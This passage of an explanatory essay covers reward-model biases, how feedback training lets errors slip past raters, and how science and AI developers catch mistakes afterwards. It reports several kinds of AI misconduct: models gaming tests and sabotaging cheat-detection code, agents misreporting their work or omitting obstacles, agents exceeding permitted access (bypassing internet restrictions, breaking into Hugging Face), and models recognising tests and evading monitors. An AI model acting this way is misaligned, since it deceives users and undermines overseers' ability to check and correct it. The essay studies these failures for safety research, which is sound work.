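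The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was stated with doubt. Hosking's crowdworkers also favored confident answers. But the study by Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models, so its results don't show how much of the bias came from raters and how much was added when the models were trained to copy them.

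Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length, expressions of doubt and answer order by removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal activations, with little loss of accuracy. Sycophancy and the preference for certain models' styles were harder to remove, probably because they are more closely tied to real signs of quality.

Correcting a reward model may not correct the policy, however. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward:

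$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here *R* is the reward model's score, *n* is the answer's length in tokens, and λ sets the penalty for each 100 tokens. With λ at 4 or 8, answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The policy got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, ordinary training on the imperfect reward model left confidence and accuracy about where they had started, so the visible damage in this experiment came from the attempted correction.

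Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. A reward model partly treats both length and confidence as signs of quality, so if one stops raising the reward, the policy can gain more from the other. Something similar happened in Williams and colleagues' booking scenario, where the policy switched to a subtler way of getting good feedback once the grader blocked the obvious one.

They also prove that a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction has worked, even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer in it. A correction that works, one that shifts the policy to another bias, and one that goes too far and lowers quality can all produce identical scores. Developers adjust the correction until the bias disappears on the test answers, but the policy then moves towards answers that the set doesn't represent. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to examine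 what the policy produces after training and measure other features as well as the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that the bias had gone.

The training experiment used answer keys and automatic measures of confidence instead of human judges. It shows that a policy can become less accurate and more confident at the same time. It did not test whether people would notice the extra mistakes, but the crowdworker evidence on confident answers suggests they would notice fewer of them.

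### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured how well people judge a policy before and after training in which both the policy and the reward model had adequate information. Chandna and colleagues' corrected setup would be a good starting point, but it would need human evaluators and a reward model trained on judgements from the same kind of people under the same time limit.

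Evaluators would judge four policies: the starting model, one trained with full stories, one trained with cut stories, and one trained on the answer key. Comparing the starting model with the full-story policy would show whether ordinary feedback training makes errors harder to catch. The cut-story policy would show how much missing information adds to that difficulty, and the answer-key policy would show what optimisation does without a flawed judge.

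By standard formulas, detecting a fall in *d* from 50% to 40% takes about 385 judgements of wrong answers for each policy. The same number of judgements of right answers would give an estimate of *f*. At three minutes per judgement, the four policies would need about 154 hours of evaluators' time, almost the same as the 150 hours in Wen and colleagues' study. The time needed would be somewhat higher in practice because judgements by the same person, or of the same question, are not independent.

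The experiment should also test policies from several points in training, in case over-optimisation begins late. It should use a more capable model than those of 2023 and 2024, because a more capable model may make different mistakes. Giving some evaluators ten minutes instead of three would show whether extra time makes up for any fall in detection.

Reading questions would still be a fairly easy test, because a patient evaluator can find the answer in the passage. The experiment would be harder to run on research papers, which have no answer key. One option is to have a policy write papers and reviewers judge them, then pay a separate team to rerun the code and check the results. The team would find errors that nobody had planted, including some in code the reviewers never saw.

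## Stakes and the correction of mistakes that get through

Reviewers and raters are rarely the last check. Other researchers can still find an error in a published paper, and developers test a model after training it. How serious a missed error is depends on how well those later checks work and how much harm it does before they catch it.

### After a paper is published

Most readers use a published result without trying to reproduce it, and those who do try often fail. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies published in 2008. A statistically significant effect appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, because the second study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed in some detail. Even this inconclusive evidence came seven years after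 the original studies were published.

Journals don't always act when someone reports an error. In 2018 Elisabeth Bik and colleagues reported finding wrongly duplicated images in 59 of the 960 papers they checked in the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. The journal corrected 41 of those papers, retracted 5 and took no action on 13. Staff of the journal's publisher took part in the study, so other journals may well do less.

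Retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, is rarer. *Nature* counted more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, a record, but over 8,000 came from one publisher, Hindawi, after paper mills had exploited its journals. *Nature* estimated that the retraction rate passed 0.2% of papers in 2022. Retraction is also slow. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and found an average gap of 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Part of that drop comes from when the data collection ended, because a paper from 2010 could appear in data collected in 2012 only if its journal had retracted it within two years.

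The same group attributed about two thirds of these retractions to misconduct and only about a fifth to honest error, so ordinary mistakes rarely lead to retraction. Later papers may also keep relying on a discredited result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that, of the papers citing a finding after it failed to replicate, only 12% mentioned the failure.

A 1998 paper in the *Lancet* shows how long the whole sequence can take. Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children and suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Other researchers tested the idea fairly soon, and in 2002 a Danish study of more than 537,000 children found no link. Ten of the paper's 13 authors withdrew its interpretation in 2004. The *Lancet* retracted the paper only in 2010, days after a UK medical tribunal had found that Wakefield acted dishonestly. Meanwhile, the share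 of English two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Newspaper coverage of the paper caused much of that fall.

Scientists therefore had good evidence against the claim after four years, and the journal took another eight to withdraw the paper. Reviewers could hardly have prevented this, because the misreported medical histories were not in the manuscript for them to check. Most flawed papers do far less harm, since few people act on them.

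### After a model is trained

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, skips a step it couldn't complete and writes a tidy report that doesn't mention the omission. A rater who sees only the reports prefers this one to a report that admits the gap. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it writes more reports like the first. Every copy of the released model then has the habit, which exposes all its users to it at once.

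The habit may also spread to tasks that no rater judged. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the spread. Because the researchers taught the tricks deliberately, the experiment shows that a habit can spread this way but not how often it happens by accident.

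Developers look for such habits by testing models on tasks they didn't use in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions, leaves bait alone while working on difficult hacking problems, and deceives users when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also used its staff's coding requests to forecast how often the model would misbehave at work. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran their own evaluations. Outside evaluators are useful mainly because they may look for faults that the training's designers never considered.

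Test results still need interpretation, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it and stop when it ends. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some of OpenAI's claims go beyond its evidence, and that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

Developers monitor models in use. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI said its monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. Users also notice faults. It took them two days or less to notice those in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. Developers can then retrain the model, or restore an older one for everyone, much faster than a journal can reach the readers of a bad paper. But they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded,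 or undo what the model did before they noticed the fault.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Mint reprinted as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. In internal tests the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

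GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness. Jain said developers have to balance keeping a model within its scope against having it persist when a task gets difficult. A grader that rewards finished tasks could push a model to exceed its scope, since asking permission delays the result and admitting a gap makes the result look worse. Jain named no cause in the interview, so this is only one plausible explanation.

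Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. An improvement in one version can therefore disappear in the next, which is a good reason to repeat the tests each time.

The decision shows that a check after training can catch faults that training left in the model or made worse. But these faults are fairly easy to test for, because a tester can compare a log of the agent's actions with what it told the user. A log would not show that an agent had chosen a poor experiment or drawn too strong a conclusion, and raters are likely to miss those errors too.

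Shelving a model protects only the people outside the company. According to Mint, many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. In one, hundreds of agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi argues that if tests and monitors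 are becoming less reliable, similar scores may hide a decline in alignment.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, separates mistakes that developers can correct afterwards from those they can't. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines a setting as low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little. People then care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The other half of the problem is handling catastrophes in high-stakes settings, where a single failure can do damage that no retraining will reverse.

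Developers in a low-stakes setting don't have to foresee every difficult case. If users start asking a new kind of question, the model may answer badly for a while, but developers can train it on those questions and the total cost of the bad answers stays small. Christiano expresses the goal as keeping the total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

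where *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before the model can learn from a past one. The average loss per decision is then about ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks with use. If *k* is 100 and the constant is 1, it is at most 0.1ρ after a million decisions and 0.01ρ after 100 million. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, the bound on the total is larger than everything there is to lose, so it guarantees nothing.

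Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for convex problems, where following the slope downhill always leads to the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect a similar bound there, but he has no proof.

Christiano's argument also assumes an objective that correctly measures how good each decision was. Retraining fixes a model that fails in unfamiliar situations, as long as someone can recognise the failure. It doesn't fix a mistake that the raters share, so low stakes alone don't make feedback training safe. Christiano accepts that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", each of which people fail to understand.

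A commenter on his post now thinks existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem. That may be fair for tasks where users eventually find out whether an answer worked, such as fixing a program that crashes, but it is harder to accept for advice whose results take years to appear.

### How reliable a rater has to be

In a low-stakes setting, raters can miss most flaws as long as they fault flawed work often enough that it earns less on average than sound work. That has to hold for each common kind of flaw, though, and someone eventually has to find the errors they miss.

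If AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and make a serious mistake in one task in a million, the expected number of failures is ten a day, or 3,650 a year. If each one costs $1,000 to correct, the yearly cost is $3.65 million, or a tenth of a cent per task, which most businesses would accept.

The same error rate is hopeless if a failure can't be undone. If failures are independent, the chance of avoiding them entirely is

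$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

With ten failures expected on the first day, the chance of having none that day is about 1 in 22,000. A 99% chance of having none for a whole year requires an error rate of about one in 360 billion.

A developer could have a rater check every task before it takes effect. To reduce the 3,650 expected failures to 0.01, the rater could miss only one failure in 365,000. A rater who catches 30% of failures would let about 2,555 through. Ten such raters, working independently and each able to stop a task, would let about 100 through. One rater with a 10% false-alarm rate would also stop a million sound tasks a day.

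Training raters affect the error rate less directly, because they judge examples and the policy then acts without them. Even if they caught every error in those examples, that wouldn't guarantee an error rate of one in 360 billion. Testing can't establish that rate either, because a developer would need about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, all resembling real use, to be 95% confident of it.

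Reducing the number of dangerous decisions is more practical. If a model made only 1,000 irreversible decisions a year, an error rate of one in 100,000 would give the same 99% chance of avoiding a failure, and about 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough to support that error rate. Developers can also require a person to approve such decisions, but that person would have to judge the decision itself, which is harder than choosing the better of two answers.

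### Whether alignment research can afford to learn from its mistakes

Scientists have often misjudged important questions and later corrected their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. No individual physicist needed reliable judgement, because others tested the idea, built on it and eventually replaced it. This kind of correction works best where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology.

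Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research on very capable systems can recover from mistakes in the same way. The critical mistake would be to conclude wrongly, in a safety assessment, that a new system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Deployment might reveal the mistake, but by then the system could have caused a catastrophe. Researchers would therefore have to judge correctly the first time, on work where optimisation pressure makes the remaining errors hard to see.

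The plan they examine also uses each generation of AI to help assess the next, so it relies on a series of assessments. If each one had an independent 2% chance of clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one mistake over ten generations would be about 18%. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a dangerous system that got through could corrupt later assessments.

This argument depends on failures being irreversible and hard to see in advance. Current models mostly fail in ways that people notice and can recover from, so alignment researchers can still learn a lot by trial and error.

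Developers can deploy a system gradually. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers before widening access for defensive work. In Christiano's terms, restricting what a system may do lowers ρ, and releasing it slowly lowers the number of decisions it makes before retraining. But rare failures may not occur during a small release. Suppose a developer gives 1% of users access for a month, which comes to 3 million tasks at the rate used above. If a serious failure happens once in 5 million tasks, there is only a 45% chance that one will occur during the trial, but after full release there would be about two a day. Gradual release also provides no protection before a system leaves the laboratory, and little against a system that behaves well until it has wider access.

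Researchers can also test their methods on weaker models, where failure does little harm. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this works today, because misaligned models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive, which lets people tell whether a method has fixed the problem. But they doubt that the methods will keep working on systems more capable than people. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater ability to evade monitors somewhat supports that doubt. However, each generation may be only slightly more capable than the last, so that researchers never have to trust a method far beyond where they tested it. That would help if methods fail gradually, but a method could also fail suddenly, for instance once a model learns to recognise the test.

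The remaining reply is to collect evidence that doesn't depend on raters' approval. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so the researchers know the answers but the agents don't. They also suggest questions that an expert can settle but a non-expert can't, which would show whether a method helps non-experts judge. In another proposal, an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and a team tries to find them with AI help. Unlike in the planted-error experiments at journals, the agent would be trying to keep the errors hidden.

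Someone still has to judge whether success on problems with known answers predicts success on problems without them, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are likely to get that judgement wrong. The evidence could still be useful, because a test that catches half of the dangerous systems raters approve would halve the number that get through, even if the raters never improved.
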